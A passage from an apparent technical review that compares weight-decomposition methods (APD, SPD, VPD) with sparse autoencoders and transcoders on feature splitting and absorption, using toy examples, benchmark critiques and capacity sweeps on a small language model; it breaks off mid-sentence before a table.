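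Counting the numbers needed to write down each piece gives a tighter figure. In the same matrix, a rank-one piece with freely chosen directions takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so 614 such pieces contain as many numbers as the matrix. The same arithmetic gives about 11,000 pieces for the whole model. This is close to 9,972, but not much should be read into the match. A mechanism that still works after coarse rounding takes fewer bits, so more such mechanisms fit.

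The counting argument also has a more basic weakness, because it bounds only the number of mechanisms in the network, but a decomposition can list pieces that correspond to no mechanism. A transcoder trained on the same network has the same number of real mechanisms to find, and it still splits features. The decomposition method itself therefore has to rule out spurious pieces.

### Pieces that add up to the weights

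Braun and colleagues argue that APD should not split features because its components must sum to the original weights. They imagine a hidden layer that applies a linear map to d dimensions. A transcoder can approximate this map with more and more latents, each active on fewer inputs, without limit. APD should find a single d-dimensional component, they argue, because adding more components to gain sparsity would break the sum. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues repeat the argument for rank-one subcomponents, where the single component becomes d subcomponents that are nearly always important together.

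A two-dimensional example, which does not come from the papers, shows both why this is appealing and where it fails. Suppose the layer copies its input, so its matrix is the identity I. The obvious decomposition has one piece for each axis, and most inputs need both. Another option is to use eight pieces of the form uuᵀ, each of which reads a direction u and writes the same direction. The eight directions are spaced 22.5 degrees apart over a half-turn. If an input x points along one of them, the matching piece returns x by itself, so L0 falls from 2 to 1.

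But the eight pieces add up to too much:

u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u₈u₈ᵀ = 4I

Each piece contributes a total of 1 to the diagonal, and the eight pieces spread this evenly over two dimensions, so each diagonal entry of their sum is 4. Dividing every piece by four corrects the sum, but a single piece then returns only x/4. Recovering x takes seven pieces (the eighth is at right angles to x and contributes nothing), which is much worse than using the two axis pieces. So it seems that the decomposition cannot both be sparse and have the correct sum.

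We can get around this by adding another component equal to −3I and never using it. The sum is then correct, and one component is still enough for each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme version of this trick in the VPD paper. Each training input x gets an invented component θₓ that only produces the network's output on x. This component has importance 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One last component equals the network's weights minus the sum of all the invented ones, and it has importance 0 everywhere. This decomposition sums exactly to the network's weights, uses one component per input and reproduces every training output. But it is a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the network, and it would not show how the network handles inputs outside the training set.

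The penalty on the leftover Δ doesn't help here, because the last component is itself one of the listed components, so Δ is zero. In the two-dimensional example, −3I has rank two, so two rank-one components can replace it in the same way.

This is awkward for APD, because it tested only one selection of components per input. Its gradient estimates might well have flagged a huge unused remainder as important, but only as a lucky side effect. Requiring the components to add up to the original weights is still useful, because it forces any excess to reappear elsewhere with the opposite sign, but the method also needs a test that detects this cancellation.

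### Removing pieces in any combination

The any-combination requirement is such a test. In the example with eight pieces, let x point along u₁. The first piece has importance 1 and the other seven have importance 0. Leave the excess in Δ, so that Δ = −3I, also with importance 0. These are some of the permitted settings:

| Other seven pieces | Δ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | x |
| half on | half on | x |
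| on | on | x |
| on | off | 4x |
| off | on | −2x |

The first three rows all give the correct output. On this input the seven other pieces contribute 3x and Δ contributes −3x, so removing them or fading them out together changes nothing. The error appears only in the last two rows, where the pieces and Δ are treated differently. This is why the VPD paper requires unimportant components to be removable in any combination. If two components can be removed together but not separately, its definition counts both as important.

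Other settings also rotate the output. Suppose x = (1, 0), Δ is off, and the only unimportant pieces left on are the three whose directions lie strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. The output is then about (2.5, 1.2), which is nearly three times the correct length and points 26 degrees away from x. Bushnaq and colleagues predict both errors when a method splits a two-dimensional mechanism into many specialized pieces.

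The test doesn't need a clever choice of masks in this case, because random ones are enough. A random mask between 0 and 1 has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. On average the seven pieces add 1.5x and Δ subtracts 1.5x, so the average output is correct. The individual outputs are not. With independent masks, the squared contributions of the seven pieces sum to 3‖x‖², and that of Δ is 9‖x‖², so

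mean squared error = (3 + 9)/12 · ‖x‖² = ‖x‖²

A network that always returned zero would do equally well.

Splitting the weights into more pieces makes the error larger. The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of pieces, using inputs of length 1. The second column gives the largest error over all input directions when only the best-matching piece is on. The other two columns are for inputs that point along one of the pieces.

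| Pieces | Largest error, one piece on | Mean squared error, random masks | Range of outputs along x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | x |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 to 2x |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1 | −2x to 4x |
| 16 | 0.10 | 4.67 | −6x to 8x |
| 32 | 0.05 | 20 | −14x to 16x |

The second column shrinks as it did for latents on a circle, and a weight decomposition gets that benefit too. But the third column counts against it, and grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces. With two pieces, Δ is zero and an unimportant piece reads nothing, so no choice of masks can do any harm, but a typical input needs both pieces.

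The requirement also prevents a simpler kind of splitting, in which a method cuts one needed piece in half. A penalty on the squared activations of a dictionary would encourage this, because one activation of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two activations of 0.5 add 0.25 each. In SPD, both halves are still necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the total penalty doubles. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this is why their importance penalty still works with exponents above 1, which would encourage splitting in a sparse dictionary.

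It also answers the worry that the importance predictor, which in VPD is larger than the network it helps to explain, does the computation itself. In the lookup table, the predictor does this by identifying the input and selecting the component that contains the answer. When the output has to stay correct with the other components on as well, selecting the right component is no longer enough, and the components have to do the computation.

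### Explanations that add up

The any-combination requirement has a second purpose, which may matter more to someone who wants to use the decomposition. Suppose a researcher explains the network's output on one input, x₁, with a set of components S₁, and its output on another, x₂, with a set S₂. One would like to put the two explanations together and have a single small network that handles both inputs. In symbols, the hope is that

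f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁)

and likewise for x₂, where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the components in S are present.

This follows if the requirement holds, because any component that is in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so leaving it on cannot affect the output there. The eight pieces do not meet the requirement. The input (1, 0) needs only the piece at 0 degrees, and an input at 45 degrees needs only the piece at 45 degrees, but when both pieces are on, they interfere and (1, 0) comes out as (1.5, 0.5). With the axis pieces, the input at 45 degrees needs both, and the same two pieces also return (1, 0) correctly.

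Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs in this way to explain narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, then broader ones, and eventually the whole network. Editing relies on the same property. If someone deletes the components a model uses in biology texts to remove its knowledge of biology, the model should behave as before on everything else. The team is unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough for explanations to add up like this.

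### What the argument assumes

For a linear layer, the argument can be made exact. Suppose the network's output is simply Wx, where W has rank d, and the any-combination requirement holds perfectly. Then:

1. Removing a single unimportant piece changes the output by U_c(V_c · x). This has to be zero, so an unimportant piece must read a direction at right angles to the input.
2. If the inputs fill the whole d-dimensional space, almost none of them is exactly at right angles to any given V_c. Every piece that does anything is therefore important on almost every input.
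3. The leftover Δ is always unimportant, so Δx must be zero for every input. Since the inputs fill the space, Δ itself is zero, and the pieces have to add up to W without it.
4. L0 is now just the number of pieces. The smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to a matrix of rank d is d.

A method that minimizes L0 under these conditions will use d pieces, however many are available, and leave the rest empty. This is a strong result, and transcoders have no equivalent. But it doesn't single out one set of d pieces. In the copying layer, any two perpendicular directions would work as well as the axes.

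Step 2 needs inputs that fill the space. If the inputs lie along only a few directions, a piece can be at right angles to many of them and so specialize. This is often desirable, because it lets the method separate mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. But the proof then no longer determines the number of pieces. The inputs in the absorption example, p and p + c, do not fill the plane they lie in.

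Step 1 works only if every change affects the output, which fails when a later ReLU erases the effect of a piece. Whether this happens depends on everything else that reaches the neuron, so it is hard to say in general how many pieces the requirement permits. For nonlinear layers, the argument therefore gives a good reason to expect less splitting but does not guarantee it.

The argument also needs training to enforce the requirement, and no training run can check infinitely many combinations. Random masks caught the eight pieces easily because Δ was a single large term. They do much worse if the cancellation is spread over many pieces. Suppose 100 unimportant pieces each add 1% of the correct output, and another 100 each subtract 1%. With random masks, the errors mostly cancel and the output is typically off by about 4%. An adversary that keeps the first hundred and removes the second doubles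 the output. VPD's adversarial search is meant to find masks like this.

A perfectly strict adversary would also reject decompositions that seem correct. If a network holds many circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit leaks a little noise into the computation, some of it positive and some negative, so the total normally stays small. An adversary could keep every circuit that pushes the output up on a given input and remove every one that pushes it down, and the arithmetic would be the same as with the 200 pieces. All the circuits it kept would then have to count as important, although the network hardly uses them.

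A systematic flaw, such as a hidden remainder, does damage on many inputs under the same masks. Random leakage changes from input to input, so masks that exploit it on one text should be fairly harmless on the next. Bushnaq and colleagues try to tell these apart by making the adversary reuse its masks across inputs, so that it cannot tune them to each one. This seems sensible, but it replaces the condition in the proof with a weaker one.

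Working with rank-one pieces has the opposite effect. For a rank-two mechanism, like the "three hours later" rotation, it should be enough that the output survives removing the whole mechanism. VPD also requires the output to survive removing either half alone, because it groups subcomponents into components only after training. The team doesn't know whether this extra strictness causes problems.

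They also have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should hold up under the ablations researchers would realistically perform, on the inputs those researchers care about. By that standard, a rare combination of masks that breaks the output on a few texts may be tolerable.

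## The opposing views: the objective is at fault, or no single grain is right

Some researchers accept that splitting and absorption are defects but blame the training objective. They think a better objective can remove most of both while still decomposing activations rather than weights. Others doubt that splitting is a defect, because they don't believe there is one correct level of detail for dividing a network into parts.

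Shi and colleagues review a 2025 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data are two round clouds of random points in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. No language model is involved, so the loss itself must favour the split.

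### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to work alone. In their main experiment the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without help, then the first 6,144, and so on in five steps up to all 65,536. Leaving aside a standard auxiliary term, the loss adds up the errors:

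loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Early latents therefore have to be broadly useful, and a later latent can't replace part of an early latent's contribution without worsening the reconstructions that use fewer latents.

The absorption example with "starts with S" (p) and "short" (c) shows the size of this effect. Let the parent p come first and the child c second, and compare the separate and merged dictionaries on the input p + c:

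| | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, first latent alone | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |

Merging still reduces activation by 0.59, but now it adds 1 to the error. If the loss includes a penalty of λ per unit of activation in the full dictionary, absorption lowers the loss only when λ is above about 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the loss for any λ above zero.

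This protection depends on the parent being in an earlier block than the child. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every term of the loss includes both, and nothing discourages the merger. Drawing the block sizes at random for each batch would sometimes separate such pairs, but Bussmann and colleagues found that fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma-2-2B.

With about 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its loss was about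 the same for both SAEs, at least when more latents were active.

Size matters most for the question of splitting, and here too nesting helps. Shi and colleagues report that on SAEBench, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every architecture except Matryoshka. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these problems are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and no fundamental barrier. (Bart Bussmann has since co-authored the VPD paper, so the two camps overlap.)

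Nesting has its own drawbacks. It imposes a hierarchy chosen by the researcher, and Shi and colleagues point out that imposing a hierarchy doesn't show that the model uses it. On models trained to play board games, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage. Small dictionaries also tend to blend features that occur together, a problem called hedging, and the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are deliberately small. If "short" made up a tenth of the inputs in the example, the best single direction for reconstructing all of them would be about p + 0.11c. Training would then push the parent latent somewhat toward writing a little of "short" for every word that starts with S. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features at different sparsity levels.

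### Tied weights

Absorption requires a mismatch within the parent latent, which reads p − c but writes p. Chanin and colleagues removed the mismatch by tying the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent reads and writes along the same direction. In their toy model with four features, the tied SAE recovered all four, including the pair that an ordinary SAE had merged. The fix also worked with ten features represented in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer exact, probably because a tied encoder cannot tilt away from overlapping neighbours as an untied one can. They did not test the fix on a language model.

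This works in the toy model because a tied parent reads p, so it activates at 1 on p + c. If the child also writes p + c, the output is 2p + c instead of p + c, and the merged solution loses its advantage.

But the argument depends on both latents being free to activate. Suppose instead that the SAE keeps only its highest-scoring latent. On p + c, the tied parent scores 1 and the merged child scores 1.41, so the SAE keeps the child and reconstructs the input exactly. On p alone, the parent scores 1 and the child 0.71, so the SAE keeps the parent and the reconstruction is again exact. The parent doesn't activate on p + c even though p is present, so this is full absorption with tied weights. The toy experiments used an L1 penalty and would not have shown it, but it resembles what happened in the TopK SAEs whose parent latents were displaced by higher-scoring ones. Tying weights therefore seems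 to address one cause of absorption but not this one.

### Sparsity over groups

Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) apply sparsity to groups of latents. Their version for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six latents. For each token, the encoder computes a six-number vector for each group, and the SAE keeps the 20 groups with the longest vectors. The sparsity limit doesn't restrict the values of the six latents within a kept group, but a separate penalty pushes each group to use fewer dimensions when it doesn't need all six.

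Once one group covers the ring of months, adding a separate latent for March has no benefit. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single feature that fills a sphere evenly, every optimal solution uses just one group, provided the group is wide enough and the dimension penalty is small. The proof doesn't extend to activations that contain several features at once.

They compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same total width, all with about 120 active latents per token:

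| GPT-2 small | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-model performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. The third row measures how well a classifier can use the latents that detect a family to identify which member, such as which weekday or country, a text mentions. In the fourth row, 100% means the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 0% means it does as badly as replacing the activations with zeros. SASA falls 1.3 points short of 100%, about four times the shortfall of the best SAE, so its reconstruction is meaningfully worse even though both scores look high.

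Much of SASA's gain on concept families may come from having bigger units. The score treats a group of six latents as one unit for SASA, but treats each latent separately for the other SAEs. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the group size from six to two, family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as for the best ordinary SAE. The improvement on the first-letter test looks more robust, because that test scores single latents in every method, and the smaller groups raised mean absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%. That improvement is also harder to explain, because "starts with S" and "short" are two features, and nothing in the theory implies that they should share a group.

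In this comparison, BatchTopK had the lowest full absorption of the three ordinary SAEs on first letters, lower than Matryoshka. The ranking was reversed on Gemma-2-2B, but this comparison used a different model, a narrower dictionary and three times as many active latents. Nesting nearly eliminated absorption on Gemma-2-2B, but it may not do so in other settings.

### Problems with the benchmarks

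Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of SAEBench's general quality measures and advised researchers to stop using two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Both delete the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. Targeted probe perturbation checks that only the intended concept is affected, and spurious correlation removal checks that a biased classifier loses its bias. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data with known features, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal than a dictionary containing the exact features.

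Bussmann and colleagues reported the clearest gains for Matryoshka SAEs in separating concepts on these two measures, so those gains are now weak evidence. The same doubt does not extend to the absorption results, since Chanin left that measure out because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than rating general quality. The fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is hard to attribute to noise, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has reported how often the measure detects absorption where there is none.

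Comparisons between similar remedies are less reliable. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. High interpretability scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has learned good features. Shi and colleagues describe controls by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze some of an SAE's weights at their random starting values or kept them close to those values. These SAEs still scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

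### The reply from weight decomposition

Goodfire accepts that Matryoshka SAEs and cross-layer transcoders have reduced some of these problems. It objects that every sparse dictionary method still treats a layer's weights as a black box and uses only the layer's inputs and outputs. One of its researchers says such methods reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and much less about the computation. In the Matryoshka example, a latent that fires on every word starting with S would describe the activations better, but it wouldn't show how the model computes first letters.

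Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a researcher needs some idea of the form of the computation before they can choose the right dictionary to fix the problem. Nesting assumes a hierarchy, and SASA assumes subspaces of at most a certain dimension. Weight components keep the network's own architecture and so avoid this guess, although the researcher still chooses to cut the matrices into rank-one pieces.

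They have some experimental support for the claim that a dictionary can match a network's output without faithfully copying each block. They trained transcoders to replace all four MLP blocks of their 67-million-parameter model and reproduce its final output. In one arrangement, every transcoder read the original network's activations. In the other, each read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Faithful copies of the blocks should do about equally well in both. Per-layer transcoders trained on the original activations raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 in that arrangement, but by roughly 2.9 to 3.5 in the other. The transcoders had apparently learned to work together only in the arrangement they were trained in. For VPD, the increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement.

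Transcoders trained one layer at a time did better, with an increase of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together. None of the transcoders used nesting or groups, so the experiment supports the general complaint but doesn't test the remedies. One could apply either remedy to a transcoder, which is at least trained to reproduce the layer's computation.

If better objectives can make splitting and absorption rare in activation space, these defects are no longer much of a reason to decompose weights. The case for decomposing weights then has to rest on the claim that weight components are closer to the computation, which needs its own evidence.

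### Splitting as a choice of resolution

On the second view, there may be little to fix, because different tasks need different levels of detail. One broad latent is enough to flag any mention of a weekday, but finding out how a model adds three days to Tuesday requires knowing which weekday it is representing.

There is some evidence that finer dictionaries can recover more. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs for board-game models in which doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved the recovery of the board state, even though the usual unsupervised scores didn't show a difference between the two sizes. But the extra detail isn't always useful. In GPT-2 small, a simple binary property (the position of a name in a sentence) was spread over at least ten latents, each of which responded to a small set of prompts with no evident theme. Defenders of the resolution view need a way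 to distinguish this from a useful split, such as the one that revealed different kinds of base64 string, and dictionary size doesn't provide one.

The same view also implies that a stable number of components is weaker evidence than it seems that a method has found the network's mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, never gives more than 768 nonzero pieces for a 768 by 3,072 matrix, however many are allowed. That limit doesn't show that the network has 768 mechanisms there. In the two-dimensional copying layer, the number of pieces is fixed but their directions are not, so repeated runs could produce different pieces each time, even though the number stayed the same.

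Bushnaq and colleagues are more open to the idea that no single grain is right than their phrase "ground truth mechanisms" suggests. They say in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks, and in an appendix they ask how true it is that there is one fixed set to find. They also say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component is. Without one, several decompositions could be equally faithful to the network, and there would be no way to tell which is best.

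Their procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components makes the choice explicit. It starts with every subcomponent on its own and merges pairs as long as this shortens a description of which components the network uses. A setting called α determines how heavily large components count against the description. For two equally common subcomponents among k components, merging is worthwhile if

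α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂ k) / 2

where q is the probability that one is important when the other is. With 10,000 components, α = 1 merges two subcomponents that coincide more than about 13% of the time, while α = 10 requires 60% and α = 100 requires 94%. The team did not tune α carefully, and it mostly studied the subcomponents without grouping them.

They even propose a form of variable resolution. A future version could predict, for each subcomponent, how accurate an explanation has to be before that subcomponent is worth including. A reader could then choose anything from a short, rough account of the model's output to a long, nearly exact one. Changing the resolution this way would only change how many subcomponents are included from the same list, whereas a larger SAE is a new list whose latents may not line up with the old ones.

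The any-combination requirement can rule out cuts that are too fine, but not cuts that are too coarse. If several pieces can be removed in any combination, their sum can be removed too, so merging pieces never breaks the requirement. Even a single component containing the whole network satisfies it trivially. The rank-one constraint and the penalties therefore have to prevent cuts that are too coarse. The grain also depends on the data. One point raised in the discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' online announcement of VPD is that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all in use on every token.

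### What remains in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about what an explanation is for, which no experiment will settle, but other parts are testable. If the defenders of weight decomposition are right, the number of alive subcomponents should level off once the decomposition has enough subcomponents available. Critics who blame sparsity in general would expect the number to keep growing as more are made available.

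A level count would support their explanation only if the trained decomposition meets the ablation condition. If it meets the condition only loosely, the penalties, the training data or the optimizer may determine how finely the method divides the weights.

Absorption needs a separate test. Activation-space remedies have been tested for absorption, with mixed results, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues make their claim about splitting. A subcomponent for a general mechanism could be unimportant on the inputs where a more specific one performs the same computation, and counting subcomponents would not reveal this.

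## Does the number of components grow when more are allowed?

The direct way to test for splitting is to allow a method more subcomponents than the network needs and count how many it uses. Researchers usually know the right number for a toy model because they designed the network, but nobody knows it for a language model. There, the test can only show whether the count changes when more subcomponents are allowed.

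### A layer that only copies its input

For the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues built a toy model that contains a copying layer like the one in the theoretical argument. The network compresses five features into the two-dimensional pentagon from the earlier example and then recovers them with a ReLU. Between these two steps sits an identity matrix I:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

Here x holds the five features, only a few of which are active at once. W is the matrix that compresses them, and b is a bias.

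A method prone to splitting could easily split I here. Because few features are active at once, many of the vectors that reach I lie along just five directions. With one piece for each direction, only one piece would need to be active per feature, whereas the correct answer usually needs two. The five pieces would add up to 2.5 times the identity, but two more pieces could cancel the excess and never count as important. The run allowed 20 pieces, so these seven would fit.

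SPD used two pieces for I, and they add up to the identity. For W it used five, one for each column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. In a larger model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it used 10 pieces for the identity matrix, again matching its number of dimensions. In both models, the pieces of W pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns, and their average length was within about 3% of the correct value. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this kind of model.

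The seven-piece solution does worse because of the random masks. With one feature active, its mean squared error at the hidden layer would be about 0.31‖x‖², while the two-piece solution has no error there if both pieces stay on.

A short calculation shows that two is the right number of components here, even though the inputs do not fill the plane evenly. If only one feature is active at a time and we ignore the final ReLU, a component is removable for a feature only if it reads a direction at right angles to that feature. The five features point to the corners of a pentagon, and no two corners lie on the same line through the centre, so each component is removable for at most one feature. With k components, the average number in use is therefore at least 0.8k, which is 1.6 for two components and 2.4 for three. Fewer than two components cannot add up to a matrix of rank two.

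This is a clean test because the identity matrix has no hidden structure to argue about. It is also an easy test, since the layer is linear and the network is tiny. The researchers report no transcoder trained on the same model for comparison. They also did not vary the number of subcomponents, so the result shows only that SPD left spare capacity unused at one size.

### Toy models in which the count came out too high

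Another model in the SPD paper has 100 input features and one MLP block with 50 neurons. It has to output x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. It has fewer neurons than functions to compute, so it spreads each function over several neurons.

Both APD and SPD cut the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each feature. This is twice the matrix's rank, but the network needs each piece for one feature and can do without it for the others, so this isn't splitting in the bad sense. APD cut the matrix that takes the neurons' outputs into about 100 pieces, again roughly one for each feature, while SPD cut it into 50. Many of SPD's 50 pieces are important together whichever feature is active, so they look like parts of a single mechanism of rank 50.

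Bushnaq and colleagues think the APD answer was wrong and blame a poor choice of k, the number of components APD may use at once. This is plausible, because a component that every input needs always takes up one of the k places. If k leaves no room for it, APD can still get the right output by dividing it among the per-feature components. But APD's components also had to add up to the original weights, and this requirement did not stop APD from dividing the matrix too finely.

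The evidence that 50 is the right number is less independent than it was for the identity matrix. The researchers were originally unsure whether the output matrix contained one mechanism or 100, and an earlier analysis based on APD had favoured 100. They changed their view largely because of what SPD found. They also note that SPD's pieces match the network's computation more closely and fit a theoretical account of such networks better. But this matrix can't be used to check SPD's count if SPD helped decide what the count should be.

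Raising the importance penalty made SPD split the same matrix too finely. It produced 50 components with a well-chosen penalty and about 100 with a much stronger one. The stronger penalty also pushed the components' importances far below 1 on the features that needed them, and the reconstruction error rose. This decomposition therefore no longer met the ablation requirement, so it doesn't contradict the theory.

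The cause later appeared to be a mathematical error. To keep training stable, SPD computed importances with a function that could return values slightly below zero. A negative importance allows a negative mask, which subtracts a piece from the network when the test should only remove it. This probably doesn't indicate a deep problem with the method, but it shows that settings other than the number of components allowed can change the count.

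In the online discussion of the SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, one reader had the opposite worry, that SPD would leave every MLP output matrix in a transformer whole. The reader argued that each of these matrices has a direct path to the final output, with no ReLU afterwards to hide small changes, so nearly all of its pieces would count as important on nearly every token. A low count could then mean that the method can't find finer structure. The reply was that a network computing many things in superposition often can't do much better than use the output matrix as one global linear map, in which case leaving it whole is correct.

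Results from the 67-million-parameter language model make the reader's worry less pressing. An MLP output matrix in that model can have rank up to 768, but Bushnaq and colleagues found an average of 92 important subcomponents per token across all six weight matrices in the last layer. So VPD was not treating the output matrix as a single block used on every token.

The remaining toy models spread the same task over two and three MLP blocks. SPD again found one piece of the input matrices per feature and left the output matrices as one large mechanism, now spanning several layers. These results depended on the random seed. The researchers suspected unlucky starting values but did not know the cause.

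### Four sizes on a language model

The main test of the claim is a capacity sweep that Bushnaq and colleagues ran on the language model. They trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition, a range of 19,456 to 155,648. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens. For comparison, they trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

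The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. The number of alive transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, and almost every latent was in use at both sizes.

The number of subcomponents active per token and the reconstruction quality also stayed about the same across the VPD runs. A flat total count doesn't rule out splitting by itself, because a larger run might divide some broad subcomponents and drop an equal number of others. But splitting normally reduces the number of active subcomponents or the reconstruction error. Neither improved when the number of allowed subcomponents grew eightfold, so there is little sign that VPD was splitting anything. The total count did not rise even though the frequency penalty favors dividing subcomponents that are often important.

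The differences between layers point the same way. In the main run every layer had 9,728 subcomponents available, and the numbers in use were very different:

| Layer | Alive | Important per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

These counts classify subcomponents as alive by their average importance. In layer 1, the attention block's query and key matrices have the same shape and each had 512 subcomponents, of which 15 were alive in the query matrix and 48 in the key matrix. If the allowance determined the count, these numbers would probably be closer. The difference must come from the network, the data or how they interact with the penalties.

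Even the smallest run in the sweep, though, allowed far more subcomponents than VPD used, and nobody has published a run with a limit of, say, 2,000. Such a run would show whether the number used rises with the limit when the limit is too low, before reaching the plateau seen in the published runs. The finding that VPD leaves extra subcomponents unused still holds, but without a smaller run it is harder to tell why.

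For example, the penalties might switch most subcomponents off early in training, whatever the network contains. The researchers advise setting the number of subcomponents allowed within about a factor of two of the true number, because training tends to work best there. The four-times run allowed over 20 times as many subcomponents as it used, but apparently still trained about as well as the others.

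The comparison with transcoders is also less controlled than it looks on a single graph. It includes only two transcoder sizes, and the transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, while the main VPD run used about 13 billion. More training might have removed some of the latents, but it seems unlikely to reverse the result, since sparse autoencoders trained by other groups split features in the same way.

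Bushnaq and colleagues add that they saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories. They give no counts for these models, so the claim is useful mainly as a sign that they did not pick one favourable case.

### Two counts for one run

The main run, which uses the standard number of subcomponents and is in the middle of the sweep, has at most about 7,000 alive subcomponents in the sweep but 9,972 elsewhere in the same paper. It is unclear why the counts differ.

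The two figures use different definitions of alive, but this doesn't explain why the sweep's count is lower. The figure of 9,972 counts subcomponents whose average importance is above one in a million. Importance is at most 1, so a subcomponent can only exceed that average if it has some importance on more than one token in a million. It should then also be alive in the sweep, where the threshold is one activation per million tokens, so the sweep's count should be at least 9,972.

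There are two likely explanations. The sweep may have counted only the MLP matrices, which would make sense because the transcoders replace only MLP blocks. Or it may have counted a subcomponent as inactive when its importance was very small. The paper does not state which is correct.

The first explanation fits the numbers fairly well. Of the 848 alive subcomponents in layer 1, 386 are in the attention matrices and 462 (54%) are in the MLP. The MLP share across the whole model would have to be 65% to 70% to reduce 9,972 to between 6,500 and 7,000, which is possible if the other layers have a higher share. The second explanation is also plausible, since the researchers ignore importances below 0.1 in some of their other analyses.

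The finding that the number of live subcomponents stays flat holds whether the sweep covered all matrices or only the MLP matrices, as long as all four runs used the same rule. But if the sweep covered only the MLP matrices, it contains no evidence about splitting in attention, where the method's developers see one of its main advantages. There would also be less spare capacity. The main run had 26,624 subcomponents in its MLP matrices, so the smallest run, at half the size, had 13,312, about twice the number alive. Over all matrices, the smallest run had nearly three times as many as it used.

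Counts by average importance would also help because the sweep relies on a count of activations. Bushnaq and colleagues warn against counting how often a subcomponent activates at all, because many activations are tiny and meaningless, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff. They recommend looking at average importance, where a sharp drop usually separates the alive subcomponents from the dead ones. Counting by average importance at all four sizes would settle most of the question of whether the number of components grows, and it would not require any new training.

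### Are they the same pieces?

Even if the count stays steady, larger runs may find different subcomponents from smaller ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for this by comparing output vectors between runs of different sizes. The output vector is the decoder direction for a transcoder latent and the write vector U for a subcomponent of an MLP output matrix. If one latent in a small dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with two or more latents in a large dictionary, the large dictionary has probably split it.

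By this measure, 57.0% of the latents in the small per-layer transcoder had more than one match in the large one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the four-times run. Cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results.

The transcoder figure is good evidence that the extra latents are mostly finer versions of the old ones. The VPD figure is much weaker evidence that nothing split, because VPD's vectors do not match well between runs in the first place. The researchers trained several methods with five random seeds each, and for every vector in one run they found the most similar vector in another. The averages were as follows:

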